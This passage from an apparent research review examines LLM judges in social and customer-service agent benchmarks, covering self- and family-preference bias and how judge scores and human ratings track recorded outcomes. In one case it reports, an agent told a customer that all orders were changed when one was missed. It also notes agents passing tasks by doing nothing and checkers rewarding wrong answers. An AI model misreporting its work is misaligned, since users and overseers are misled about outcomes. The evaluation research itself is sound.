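Newer training studies still collect human judgments. Feng and colleagues had human experts evaluate *SAVOIR*, and Wang and colleagues had three annotators independently score 100 conversations for *SocialRL*. The judge's scores correlated with the annotators' average at 0.930 for goal completion and 0.946 for relationship change. In a separate check of 497 turn-level rewards, the correlation was 0.816.

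These correlations are much higher than the 0.71 and 0.56 that GPT-4 reached on SOTOPIA's goal and relationship dimensions in 2023. The judge's instructions may partly explain the difference. Under the goal-completion prompt printed in *SocialRL*, the judge marks only success or failure, and it can count a goal as achieved only if it can quote a line in which the other character clearly agrees. Like a checklist, this format depends less on the judge's opinion than a score from 0 to 10 does.

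However, the study doesn't report the annotators' average scores or separate results for trained and untrained agents, so readers can't tell whether training increased the judge's offset. A high pooled correlation doesn't rule out an increase. On one of the study's benchmarks, training raised the success rate of the Qwen2.5-7B agent from 42.3 to 52.3 percent. At those rates, a judge scoring 50 conversations from each version would find about 21 successes before training and 26 after it. If four of the five extra successes were mistakes and the judge made no others, its correlation with human ratings across all 100 conversations would still be 0.92.

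Of *SOTOPIA-π*, *Sotopia-RL*, AMPO and *SocialRL*, only *SOTOPIA-π* reports average scores from both the judge and the human raters for the same number of matching conversations before and after training. The best direct measurement of how training affects the offset between judge and human scores therefore uses a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge, which newer studies have mostly replaced.

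## Judges from the same model family as the agent

In the *SOTOPIA-π* study, the GPT-4 judge's offset from human ratings grew most after the agent was trained on GPT-4's own conversations, possibly because the judge gave higher scores to conversation in its own style. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than its quality warrants. *Family preference* is the tendency to do the same for output from other models in its line or from its developer, as could happen when GPT-5 scores GPT-4o.

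A high score for a relative isn't evidence of either. On SOTOPIA, GPT-4 scored GPT-4 agents well above Llama-2 agents for goal completion, but so did the human raters. Preference is only the part of the judge's gap that better work doesn't explain:

preference = [J(own) − Q(own)] − [J(others) − Q(others)]

J is the judge's average score and Q is the true quality on the same scale. Nobody can observe Q directly, so the methods below differ mainly in what they use instead.

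### The raw score difference

The simplest method leaves quality out:

raw difference = J(own) − J(others)

Comparing the scores a judge gives its own output with those it gives other models' output measures self-preference correctly only if the outputs are equally good. Otherwise, accurate scores look biased when the judge's own output is better, and inflated scores can go unnoticed when it is worse.

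*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the raw difference wrongly suggests that a judge overrates its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B and preferred its own 52.3 percent of the time, a raw lead of 4.6 points. But a panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time, so by the panel's standard, Qwen slightly underrated them.

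### The difference from a gold judgement

Chen and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure called the DBG score, for the difference between a biased judge and a gold one:

DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Here δ is the quality gap between the two answers, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a gap into a probability of winning. E is the average over all questions. In practice, the score is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the gold win rate. Qwen2.5-72B's score is −2.2 points.

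The same bias produces a smaller DBG score when one answer is clearly better. With b at 0.4, the score is 9.9 points if the two answers are equally good, but only 1.5 if the judge's own answer is much better (δ = 3), because there are few comparisons left for the bias to change. DBG scores from different pairs of models are therefore hard to compare.

Poor judgement can also look like self-preference on this measure. Chen and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored only 2.1. They conclude that larger models are less biased, but the small model might have been unable to distinguish good answers from bad. If the gold judges gave it 8 percent of the wins and it chose at random, it would give itself 50 percent and get a DBG score of 42 without favouring its own answers.

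The gold judgements came from a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In 100 comparisons between two Llama models, the larger model's win rate was 63 percent with human annotators and 66 percent with the panel, but the annotators and the panel agreed on only 74 of the 100 comparisons. The panel is a reasonable guide to averages, but any preference common to all three models will be counted as quality.

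### A regression with self and family terms

*Play Favorites* uses human ratings as the reference and estimates both kinds of preference together:

judge's score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ × human score + γⱼ × self + λ × family + η + error

The term δⱼ is judge j's general leniency (not the quality gap of the previous formula), and βⱼ is how much its score rises when the human score rises by one point. "Self" is 1 when the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. "Family" is 1 when another model from the judge's family wrote it and 0 otherwise. The coefficients γⱼ and λ therefore measure self-preference and family preference separately. The remaining terms are a constant α and an adjustment η for the dimension. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and α, δ and η are all 0, the judge gives an answer with a human score of 0.5 a score of 0.40 when an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 when the judge wrote it.

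The study covered nine judges and 5,364 answers to single questions and summarisation tasks. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and judges in both the GPT and Claude families favoured answers from other models in their family. These effects were small, but the differences between good models were also small. Self-preference was about as large as the 0.02-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

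Noise in the human ratings can create effects of this size. The three raters' alpha averaged 0.28, which gives their mean a reliability of roughly 0.54. A regression on that mean therefore captures only about 54 percent of any real difference in quality, and the rest ends up in the self term. If a judge's own answers are 0.05 points better than the others, about 0.023 points will look like self-preference. For the same reason, a weak model will seem to underrate its own answers. Noise can't easily explain the whole effect, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favored two weaker Claude models. The self-preference of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also remained when *Play Favorites* replaced the human scores with those of judges from other families.

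### The difference of differences between two judges

When there are no human ratings, a judge from another family can supply the comparison. Suppose two judges score the same conversations on a 7-point scale:

| | Judge A's family | Other agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Judge B | 4.7 | 4.45 | 0.25 |
| A minus B | 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The estimate is (6.0 − 4.7) − (5.0 − 4.45), or 0.75. Judge B is stricter with everyone, but the subtraction cancels any constant difference in strictness. It also cancels the quality of the conversations, because both judges read the same ones.

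The 0.75 measures how far the judges disagree about A's family, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. If A's family really is 0.25 points better than the other agents, judge A overrates it by 0.75. If it is 1.0 point better, judge A is right and judge B is biased against it. If the true difference is 0.6 points, each judge accounts for about half of the disagreement. Only a third source, such as human ratings, can tell these cases apart.

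The estimate also grows if judge B's own family is among the "other agents" and judge B favours it. Suppose a fifth of the other agents are B's relatives and B gives each of them an extra 0.5 points. That raises B's average for the whole group by 0.1. Without the favouritism, it would have been 4.35, B's gap would have been 0.35, and the estimate would have been 0.65. In general,

estimate = A's preference for its family + p × B's preference for its family

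where p is the share of B's relatives among the other agents. This assumes that neither judge has any other bias between the groups.

Subtracting also doesn't correct for differences in how widely judges spread their scores. If judge A's model family really is better and judge A spreads its scores more widely than judge B, judge A will show a larger gap between the families even if it doesn't favor its own.

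### Complaint handling

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from interactive dialogue. In the study, agents handle complaints from a simulated customer who reveals the facts gradually. A judge then scores from 1 to 5 how well the agent treated the customer, how well it ran the process, and how fair the remedy was.

Four judges scored the same dialogues by seven agents. Ng and colleagues converted each judge's scores to standard deviations from its own average, which removes differences in both strictness and spread. They then calculated

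advantage = judge's standardised score − mean standardised score from the other three judges

and averaged this over each agent's dialogues.

| Judge | Advantage for its own dialogues | Highest advantage for another model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.07 (Qwen3-32B) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.05 (GPT-4o mini) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.13 (GPT-5) |
| GPT-5 | 0.09 | 0.07 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |

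Every judge gave its largest advantage to its own dialogues, and all four advantages were statistically significant. The pattern is convincing for Llama and Qwen. DeepSeek and GPT-5 favoured their own dialogues by only 0.02 more than each other's, so chance could easily explain why their own came first.

GPT-5 is the only judge in the study with other models from its family among the agents, and it didn't favour them. Its advantage for GPT-4o was not significant (0.03), and its advantage for GPT-4o mini was significantly negative (−0.12). The study therefore found evidence of self-preference but not of family preference.

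GPT-5's advantage was the smallest, but this doesn't prove that it was the fairest judge. The advantage is measured relative to the other three judges, so it doesn't reveal an error that all four share. GPT-5 also played the customer in the main experiments. If it did so here too, every dialogue contained some of its writing, which might have made its own agent stand out less. Ng and colleagues collected human ratings of 200 dialogues, and GPT-5's scores correlated with them at 0.79 to 0.83. But they don't report these ratings by agent, so readers can't use them to check whether GPT-5 overrated itself.

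The preferences had little effect on the ranking. All four judges put GPT-5 first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro second, Qwen3-32B third and GPT-4o fourth. The only difference was that DeepSeek ranked Llama 3.3 70B below Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the other three judges ranked it above.

### Customer service in GAUGE

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), which mainly compares judges with recorded outcomes, also applied the difference of differences to 25 customer-service agents. Claude Opus 4.8 rated Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and its margin over GPT-5.5 was 0.75 points larger for these agents than for others on a 7-point scale. The same comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.67 points. The Claude agents were all versions of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so neither Claude judge was rating its own model, and any preference behind the effect would be for the model family.

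Three of the 19 non-Claude agents were GPT models, so some of the 0.75 points may come from GPT-5.5 favouring its own family. If both judges favoured their own families equally and every agent counted equally, each judge would favour its family by 0.75 / (1 + 3/19), or about 0.65 points.

The estimate cancels out only a constant difference in strictness between the judges, although Bodhwani and colleagues call it scale-invariant. The Claude agents completed about 78 percent of their tasks on average and the other agents about 51 percent, so the Claude agents probably deserved higher scores. If Opus 4.8 also spread its scores more widely than GPT-5.5 did, part of the 0.75 comes from that difference in spread.

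The agents' rankings suggest that GPT-5.5 may account for some of the disagreement. By task success, the six Claude agents had an average rank of 5.5 out of 25. Opus 4.8 ranked them lower, at 7.7 on average, and GPT-5.5 lower still, at 10.5. Opus 4.8 therefore didn't favor the Claude agents relative to their task success, at least in the ranking. Both judges put the three GPT agents in the top three places, although by task success they ranked third, seventh and ninth. But the judges were scoring service as well as success, and the GPT agents may have given better service.

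The two judges ranked the agents in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.92. A 0.75-point preference matters more when a company accepts any agent that scores above a fixed threshold, because it could turn a rejection into an acceptance.

### Does a longer conversation dilute the preference?

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested for self-preference in medical conversations of two, four, six and eight turns, with eight models as both participants and judges. It compared how highly each model ranked its own conversation with how highly outside judges ranked the same one. All 32 estimates, one for each model at each length, were positive, and they showed no consistent trend with length (p = 0.13). This gives no reason to expect that self-preference disappears in dialogue. It might still be weaker in a SOTOPIA episode, where the agent's partner writes half of the turns and less of the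 text comes from the judge's own model. Episodes can also run to 20 turns, well beyond the eight tested, and medical advice is very different from haggling.

### A controlled test with four families

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Who Judges Matters* to isolate family preference. They used four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A model from each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge scored its own answers, so self-preference couldn't affect the result.

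If a judge picked the same answer in both orders, that answer got one point. If swapping the order changed the winner, each answer got half a point. The table shows the share of points that went to each family's answers:

| Family | From its own family's judge | From the other three judges | Raw difference | Corrected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 points | 7.6 points |
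| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | 7.6 points |

The raw difference compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families. By this measure, Qwen looks very biased and Yi looks neutral. The corrected difference holds the answers fixed and changes the judge:

corrected difference for family f = P(f, f) − mean of P(j, f) over the other judges j

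where P(j, f) is the support that judge j gives to family f. Now Qwen and Yi have the same preference. Qwen looked worse because its answers were the best of the four, and Yi looked better because its answers were the weakest. Across the four families, the raw difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers.

The average corrected difference was 6.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). This slightly overstates how much each judge favoured its own family, because every comparison has a winner and a loser. A Yi judge that favours Yi also takes points from Qwen, which makes the Qwen judge's scores for Qwen look higher by comparison. On average, judges gave their own family 55.1 percent of the points, 5.1 points more than an even split. The other 1.7 points (after rounding) come from judges giving one another's families less than an even share.

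Awuni and colleagues also checked whether hidden differences in quality could explain the result. Two people compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266 of 400 pairs (kappa 0.482). Adding their verdicts to a regression on the matching items changed the family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382. Because the two people agreed only moderately, they may have missed small differences in quality. When the team repeated the judging with smaller judges and more precise calculations, the average corrected difference was nearly identical, at 6.6 points.

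The judges were also unreliable in that swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4 percent of cases, and in 78.8 percent for Gemma. Counting these cases as ties prevents a habit of choosing the first answer from being mistaken for family preference, but also hides any family preference in those cases. Among the judgements that didn't change with the order, the average difference was 21.1 points. That figure isn't a better estimate of the true effect, because Qwen supplied far more of these judgements than Gemma.

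### Why a judge might favour its relatives

One possible cause of this favouritism is that judges recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. *Play Favorites* points out that their study measured favouritism by comparing a judge's scores for itself and for others, so a judge could be counted as biased when its own text was better. Correctly recognising their own text can't explain the results of Awuni and colleagues, whose judges never saw their own answers, though a judge might mistake text from another model in its family for its own.

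Familiarity has stronger support. A language model assigns a probability to each token (piece of text) given the text before it, so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to a judge. Awuni and colleagues did this for the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, which means the judge assigned tokens in its own family's answers about twice the probability on average.

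They then added this measure to a regression that already controlled for answer quality, style and length. The family coefficient fell 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116. For two evenly matched answers, this lowers the related model's predicted chance of winning from about 57 percent to 53 percent. The remaining effect was significant (p = 0.006).

This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61 percent of family preference. A judge may find an answer predictable because it is clear and well organised, and reward it for the same reasons. Coefficients in this kind of regression can also shift when researchers add a variable, even one that explains none of the effect. To test causation, researchers would need to make answers more or less predictable without changing their quality.

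Shared style is a related explanation. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of both competing models in the same style, either attractive or humorous. With the attractive style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. With the humorous style, the score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4 to 5.9. Both models were competing with larger versions of themselves. However, a strong model may improve a weak model's answer when rewriting it, which would narrow the quality gap and lower the DBG score of a judge that was partly guessing. Chen and colleagues found that numerical representations of the texts before and after rewriting largely overlapped. This suggests that the topic survived, but it does little to show whether quality changed.

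Training on the same data had a similar effect. A Llama model and a Qwen model trained on the same set of conversations had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the standard versions. The two models may have come to write alike, judge alike or both.

Awuni and colleagues tested a measure of style similarity, and it didn't predict the judges' choices (p = 0.91). But their measure captured broad similarities in meaning and style, and could have missed habits such as making lists or hedging. None of these experiments tested the equivalent habits in conversation, which might be thanking the other person in every turn or proposing a compromise early.

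Chen and colleagues also measured attention in two Llama models and found that each gave its own answers more attention than the other model gave them. This is weak evidence of why a model might favor its own answers, because attention shows which words a model draws on, not how it rates them.

### Judges that don't favour themselves

Not all LLM judges favor their own answers. In *Play Favorites*, Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. This bias was strongest on faithfulness (whether an answer added unrelated information), where human raters saw little difference between models. Llama and Mistral judges also showed no preference for their own model families.

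*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often each judge preferred feedback from a model in its own family with how often other judges preferred that model's feedback. The rates for the Gemma and Llama judges were 3.80 and 2.63 points higher than the other judges' rates, while the Qwen judge's rate was 2.78 points lower. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests responses to child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of judges being more lenient with models from their own families.

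The results for one model can also vary between tasks. GPT-4o favoured itself in *Play Favorites*, but *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found relatively little self-preference in GPT-4o on tasks that included images. All the models in the 2026 paper favoured themselves to some degree, but the evidence for family preference is weaker. Among Qwen-based models, nine of the 12 scores for one model's preference for another were positive. If positive and negative scores were equally likely, nine or more would be positive about 7 percent of the time.

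A judge has less room to favor its own answers when it can check them against a correct one. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions about a passage and judges compare those answers with the correct ones. The team counted how often a model accepted its own answer when all six other judges rejected it. This happened in less than 1 percent of cases for three of the four models and in 5.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Even the 5.8 percent may reflect general leniency rather than self-preference, because Ho and colleagues don't compare it with how often Llama alone accepted other models' wrong answers.

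If this pattern carries over to social interaction, family preference should be weaker on goals with a clear result, such as a price, than on believability or relationship. Most judges in *Play Favorites* also showed more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries. Nobody has yet compared family preference across SOTOPIA's dimensions.

### GPT-4's three roles in SOTOPIA

The 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 as writer, agent and judge. People also rated some of the episodes, so the study offers a rough test of whether GPT-4 favoured its own agents.

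The published averages show no sign that GPT-4 favored its own agents. Relative to the human raters, it appears to have been less generous to them than to other models' agents. On goal completion, GPT-4 scored its own agents 0.32 points higher than the raters did, but it scored GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 agents 1.19 points higher on average. The difference between these gaps is −0.87 on goal completion and about −1.4 on believability.

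This may be an effect of the scale. A judge that avoids low scores overrates weak agents more than strong ones, and GPT-4's agents were the strongest. The regression in *Play Favorites* accounts for this with β, the amount by which the judge's score rises for each point on the raters' scale. The value of β for GPT-4 is unknown. If its scores and the raters' were equally spread out, β would equal their correlation, 0.71, and the estimated self-bias on goal completion would be −0.12, practically zero. If β were 0.5, the estimate would be +0.42. The averages are therefore compatible with GPT-4 underrating its own agents, overrating them or doing neither.

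The comparison group is also poor because it includes GPT-3.5, which comes from the same developer as GPT-4. A preference for the whole GPT family would raise the scores on both sides of the comparison and partly cancel out. Without GPT-3.5, the group would contain only Llama-2.

The conversations between GPT-4 agents and people on SOTOPIA's hard tasks don't show whether the judge favours GPT-4 either. On goal completion, the judge scored GPT-4 agents 0.40 points lower than the raters did and their human partners 0.58 points lower, a difference of 0.18 points in GPT-4's favour. But it scored people who talked to other people 0.10 points higher than the raters did, and compared with that group, the difference is 0.50 points against GPT-4. The groups are too small to choose between the two results.

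The individual scores behind these averages could give a better answer because researchers could use them to estimate β directly, though with limited precision. If the 180 rated episodes between models contain 120 performances by GPT-4 and 240 by others, and the judge's typical error is 3 points, the self-preference estimate would have a margin of about ±0.7 points. That margin could change because the two agents in an episode share a transcript. Noise in the ratings would also push the estimate upwards, since GPT-4's agents were the best.

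Human ratings can't show whether GPT-4's agents had an advantage because GPT-4 wrote the scenarios. A model may be better at playing characters and pursuing goals that it worded itself. Human raters would then rightly give its agents higher scores and agree with the judge, but the ranking would be unfair to other models. Zhou and colleagues checked the scenarios by hand and removed 10 percent of them, which improves quality but doesn't address this possible advantage. Testing for it would require running the same agents in scenarios by other writers.

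The ratings also apply only to the 2023 judge. In *Sotopia-RL*, GPT-4o was the main judge, and the baseline agent had learned by imitating GPT-4o. If GPT-4o scored its own style more highly, this could have raised the scores of both the baseline and the agents that kept some of that style through later training. The reported gains could therefore be overstated or understated.

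## Checking judges and raters against recorded outcomes

Most validation studies treat human ratings as the right answer. When an interaction leaves a *recorded outcome*, a result fixed without any judge or rater, researchers can check the raters as well as the judge. In GAUGE, the customer-service study that also measured family preference, raters agreed closely with one another and with two judges, but their ratings didn't show which conversations had solved the customer's problem.

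### How GAUGE compared ratings with results

GAUGE's main tasks come from *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight or return an order. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and edits records in a database, and has to follow the company's written policy. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state. Some retail tasks add a check by a language model, but this changed the result in only 4.5 percent of the cases where it applied.

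Bodhwani and colleagues tested 25 agent configurations from six providers (13 models, nearly all at two temperature settings) and collected 3,691 usable transcripts. They also made a separate set of 720 transcripts with 12 versions of one agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They deliberately broke four of these versions, for instance by cutting the agent off after six steps.

Three people rated 150 transcripts. The transcripts appear to come from the second set, because the paper gives an average human rating for each of the 12 versions. The human results therefore apply to a mixture of working and broken agents, not to the 25 configurations.

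Each rater read all 150 transcripts without knowing which agent had produced them or whether it had succeeded. They scored satisfaction, respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return from 1 to 7. They saw only the text a customer would see, and were told to rate how it felt to be served, not the mechanics.

### Satisfied raters and failed tasks

By the usual standard, the judges did very well. Claude Opus 4.8's scores correlated with the raters' satisfaction at 0.846 and GPT-5.5's at 0.827, against a human ceiling of 0.85. Either judge agreed with the raters about as well as another person would have. But satisfaction had no visible connection with success:

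| Raters' satisfaction | Task failed | Task succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or higher | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Below 5 | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

With only 40 satisfying conversations, the 57.5 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 42 to 71 percent, so we can't rule out a modest connection between satisfaction and success from the table alone. Across the whole scale, however, the correlation was −0.147, meaning that higher satisfaction went with slightly less success. The other four ratings were also only weakly correlated with success, with correlations between −0.17 and 0.09.

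In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, V-necked shirt. The agent reported that both changes had gone through, but it had missed one order, so the task failed. The raters gave the conversation an average satisfaction score of 5.5.

The raters couldn't have known about the missed order, because nothing in the visible text revealed it, and they answered the question they were given, which was how the service felt. GAUGE therefore doesn't show that people are bad at recognising success when they have the evidence. SOTOPIA's raters have better access to the outcome because there is no hidden database. For example, if a buyer pays 84 dollars for a chair, that price is recorded in the transcript they read.

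Some successes also displease the customer. If a ticket is non-refundable, the agent succeeds by refusing the refund, and the customer may leave annoyed. Satisfaction scores can also vary with the customer's temperament. Bodhwani and colleagues gave their simulated customers six personalities. Agents succeeded equally often with anxious and sceptical customers, but a judge's satisfaction scores for the two groups differed by 1.2 points.

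Satisfaction looks more informative when averaged for each agent. The raters gave the eight working versions an average of 4.17 and the four broken ones 3.35, and three of the broken versions had the lowest averages. The fourth, which stopped after six steps, completed no tasks but had the second-highest average of the 12 (4.64), presumably because it was helpful and polite until it was cut off. So the raters' satisfaction could expose a broken agent that was also clumsy, but not one that was pleasant to deal with until it failed.

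Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar problem in an existing set of 50 maths-tutoring conversations. People rated 31 of them at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of those 31 ended with a wrong answer. One tutor received a 10 after congratulating the student on getting 165, although the tutor's own working implied an answer of 330. To tell whether high ratings tracked correct answers, we would also need the error rate in the other 19 conversations.

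### A judge that sees the work

Bodhwani and colleagues used two kinds of judge to score the 25 agents. One played a supervisor, who saw the task and the agent's tool calls (its database lookups and edits) and mainly scored whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the request. The other played an ordinary shopper, who saw only the conversation and scored how it felt.

| Judge's role | Failure rate when the judge scored 5 or higher | Failure rate overall | AUC |
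|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |
| Shopper | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |

AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen successful conversation higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.50, so the shopper's scores were useless for telling successful conversations from failed ones. The supervisor's scores were useful but far from reliable. The supervisor judge also gave the T-shirt conversation a 7, even though the tool calls showed what the agent had changed.

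Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it sees, not on the model's capability. Their comparison can't establish this, because the two judges had different instructions as well as different evidence. The supervisor judge, which saw everything, was told to put policy and results first. The shopper judge, which saw only the conversation, was told to ignore anything behind the scenes. A cleaner test would swap the instructions but leave each judge's evidence unchanged.

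The difference still matters for validation. If a supervisor judge detects the missed T-shirt order and scores the conversation 1, the score is correct about the outcome but lowers the judge's agreement with the human ratings. A research group that chose its judge by that agreement could pick one that misses such failures.

### Good rankings and close decisions

The supervisor judge, based on Claude Opus 4.8, was much better at ranking agents than at recognising individual successes. Its average scores for the 25 agents had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their success rates. Each agent had about 148 conversations, enough for most of the judge's random errors to average out, and the success rates ranged from 28 to 87 percent. The correlation was 0.93 when GPT-5.4, rather than Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the customers.

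Splitting the agents into pairs shows where the remaining errors are:

| Difference in success rate | Pairs | Pairs in which the judge preferred the worse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 percentage points | 87 | 27 (31%) |
| 10 points or more | 211 | 2 (0.9%) |

The judge misordered only 29 of the 298 pairs, which is why the overall correlation is so high. But 27 of the 29 errors were in close pairs. When agents were less than 5 points apart, it chose the worse one 45 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Close pairs made up 30 percent of all pairs but 55 percent of pairs among the better half of the agents. A company choosing between two good candidates would therefore often be comparing a close pair, where the judge is least accurate.

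The 31 percent is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of 11.6 to 50 percent, because many pairs share an agent or a base model. It also includes errors in the recorded ranking. Suppose that two agents would succeed on 80 and 75 percent of tasks in the long run, and each attempts 148. If the attempts are independent, the difference between their recorded success rates has a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 148 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 148) = 0.048

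or 4.8 points. The record itself would then put the worse agent ahead about 15 percent of the time, and a perfect judge would appear to have made a mistake.

Bodhwani and colleagues are inconsistent about how much of the judge's error comes from the recorded outcomes. In one appendix, they argue that noise in the recorded ranking doesn't explain the 31 percent error rate, because different scoring methods misorder different pairs. In another, they report that averaging four judges still leaves 27 errors because the judges misorder the same pairs, which they attribute to the limited resolution of the recorded outcomes. Letting the judge decline to rank pairs with close scores cut its error rate to 14.8 percent, but it then ranked fewer than half of the close pairs.

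In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare automated rankings of language models with a ranking based on human votes, using a measure that largely avoids this problem. It counts a pair of models only if their human ratings are close but the 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap, so that people can tell the two models apart. Agreement still fell sharply for close pairs, which suggests that noise in the human ranking doesn't fully explain the drop.

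The same pattern appears in search evaluation. In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), Kendall's tau between automated and human rankings was 0.89 overall but only 0.51 among the top 20 systems. The top system in the automated ranking came fifth in the human one. GAUGE's 0.94 is also partly due to the weak agents at the bottom of its ranking. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns about this effect in search evaluation.

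### When the record is wrong

A program can tell with certainty whether an order changed, but the person who wrote the task decides whether it should have, and that person can make mistakes. In many of the original τ-bench tasks, the right outcome was an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the benchmark's airline tasks and 6 percent of its retail tasks. The τ²-Bench team later reviewed its tasks for unclear instructions and for problems with more than one valid solution.

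Such problems are easy to miss. The Decoder described an airline task in which a customer wanted to change a Basic Economy booking, which the policy didn't allow. The expected answer was a refusal, but Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy allowed cabin upgrades and that the customer could change the flight after upgrading. The benchmark scored this as a failure. The customer would presumably have been happy with the solution, though the airline might have considered it a loophole.

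Checkers can also be too lenient. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks that test whether models apply written rules. In one task, the agent had to tell managers what some equipment would cost and whether their budgets would cover it. Replies that got the budget question backwards still received full marks because the checker looked only for the totals.

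The strongest challenge to the interpretation in GAUGE is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks from τ-bench, then asked them whether the agent had succeeded. People called 70.6 percent of the recorded failures successful and 33 percent of the recorded successes unsuccessful or only partly successful, so they reported success about as often after a recorded failure as after a recorded success.

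This result is much like GAUGE's, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute it to the program. They argue that it rejects valid alternative solutions and treats a correct refusal the same as a completed request. Their survey, however, had separate answers for a task that failed and a request that the policy didn't allow. If a customer chose the second answer after a correct refusal, the program and the customer could both have been right, but the study would count them as disagreeing.

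Both readings probably explain some of the disagreements. The customers couldn't see the database either, so they had no basis to dispute the program's findings about what the agent had changed. But they might have been right that a different change would also have solved the problem. Finding out how often each side was wrong would require checking the disputed conversations against the logs.

A fixed record can also leave out what the user asked for. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users put standard computer tasks in their own words. One user wanted to confirm the price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent stopped to check and the user rated it 5 out of 5, but the checker failed it because no offer had gone out. Stops the user had requested accounted for 11.2 percent of the cases in which an agent lost points. A language model played the users, so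 these ratings illustrate a flaw in the checker but don't measure what real people think.

### Judge scores in SocialGym's games

He and colleagues also used the results of their games to test SOTOPIA's scales. Qwen3.8-27B read the transcripts of all 4,588 episodes in their main tournament and scored every player on the seven dimensions. For the 18 competitive games, they compared each pair of players who had finished the same episode with different results. For each pair, the judge received 1 point if the more successful player had the higher average score, and 0.5 if the two averages were equal.

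Over 15,501 pairs, the judge averaged 92.5 percent. Without the goal dimension, it averaged 81.0 percent. Random scores would get 50 percent.

The 92.5 percent is less impressive than it looks because the transcripts include the outcome. If a transcript of Werewolves shows that the villagers won, the judge only needs to read that and give the villagers higher goal scores. The result is still some evidence for the judge, since one that misread endings or preferred charming losers would have done worse. But it doesn't show that the judge can work out who did well when no rule decides the winner, as when Maya gave up the larger bedroom "for now".

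The 81.0 percent is harder to interpret. It could mean that believability, knowledge and secret-keeping help players win. It could also come from differences between the models, because stronger ones win more often and write better dialogue. Average believability ranged from 4.7 for Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, to 8.0 for GPT-5-mini, the strongest. Or the judge may have scored winners higher on everything else because it could see that they had won. Removing the ending from each transcript and comparing only evenly matched models would help separate these explanations.

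The judge's average scores for the ten models had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their game ratings, or 0.95 without the goal dimension. The models ranged from very small to fairly strong, so this test resembles GAUGE's comparison of widely separated agents. It provides little evidence about whether the judge could rank ten models of similar strength.

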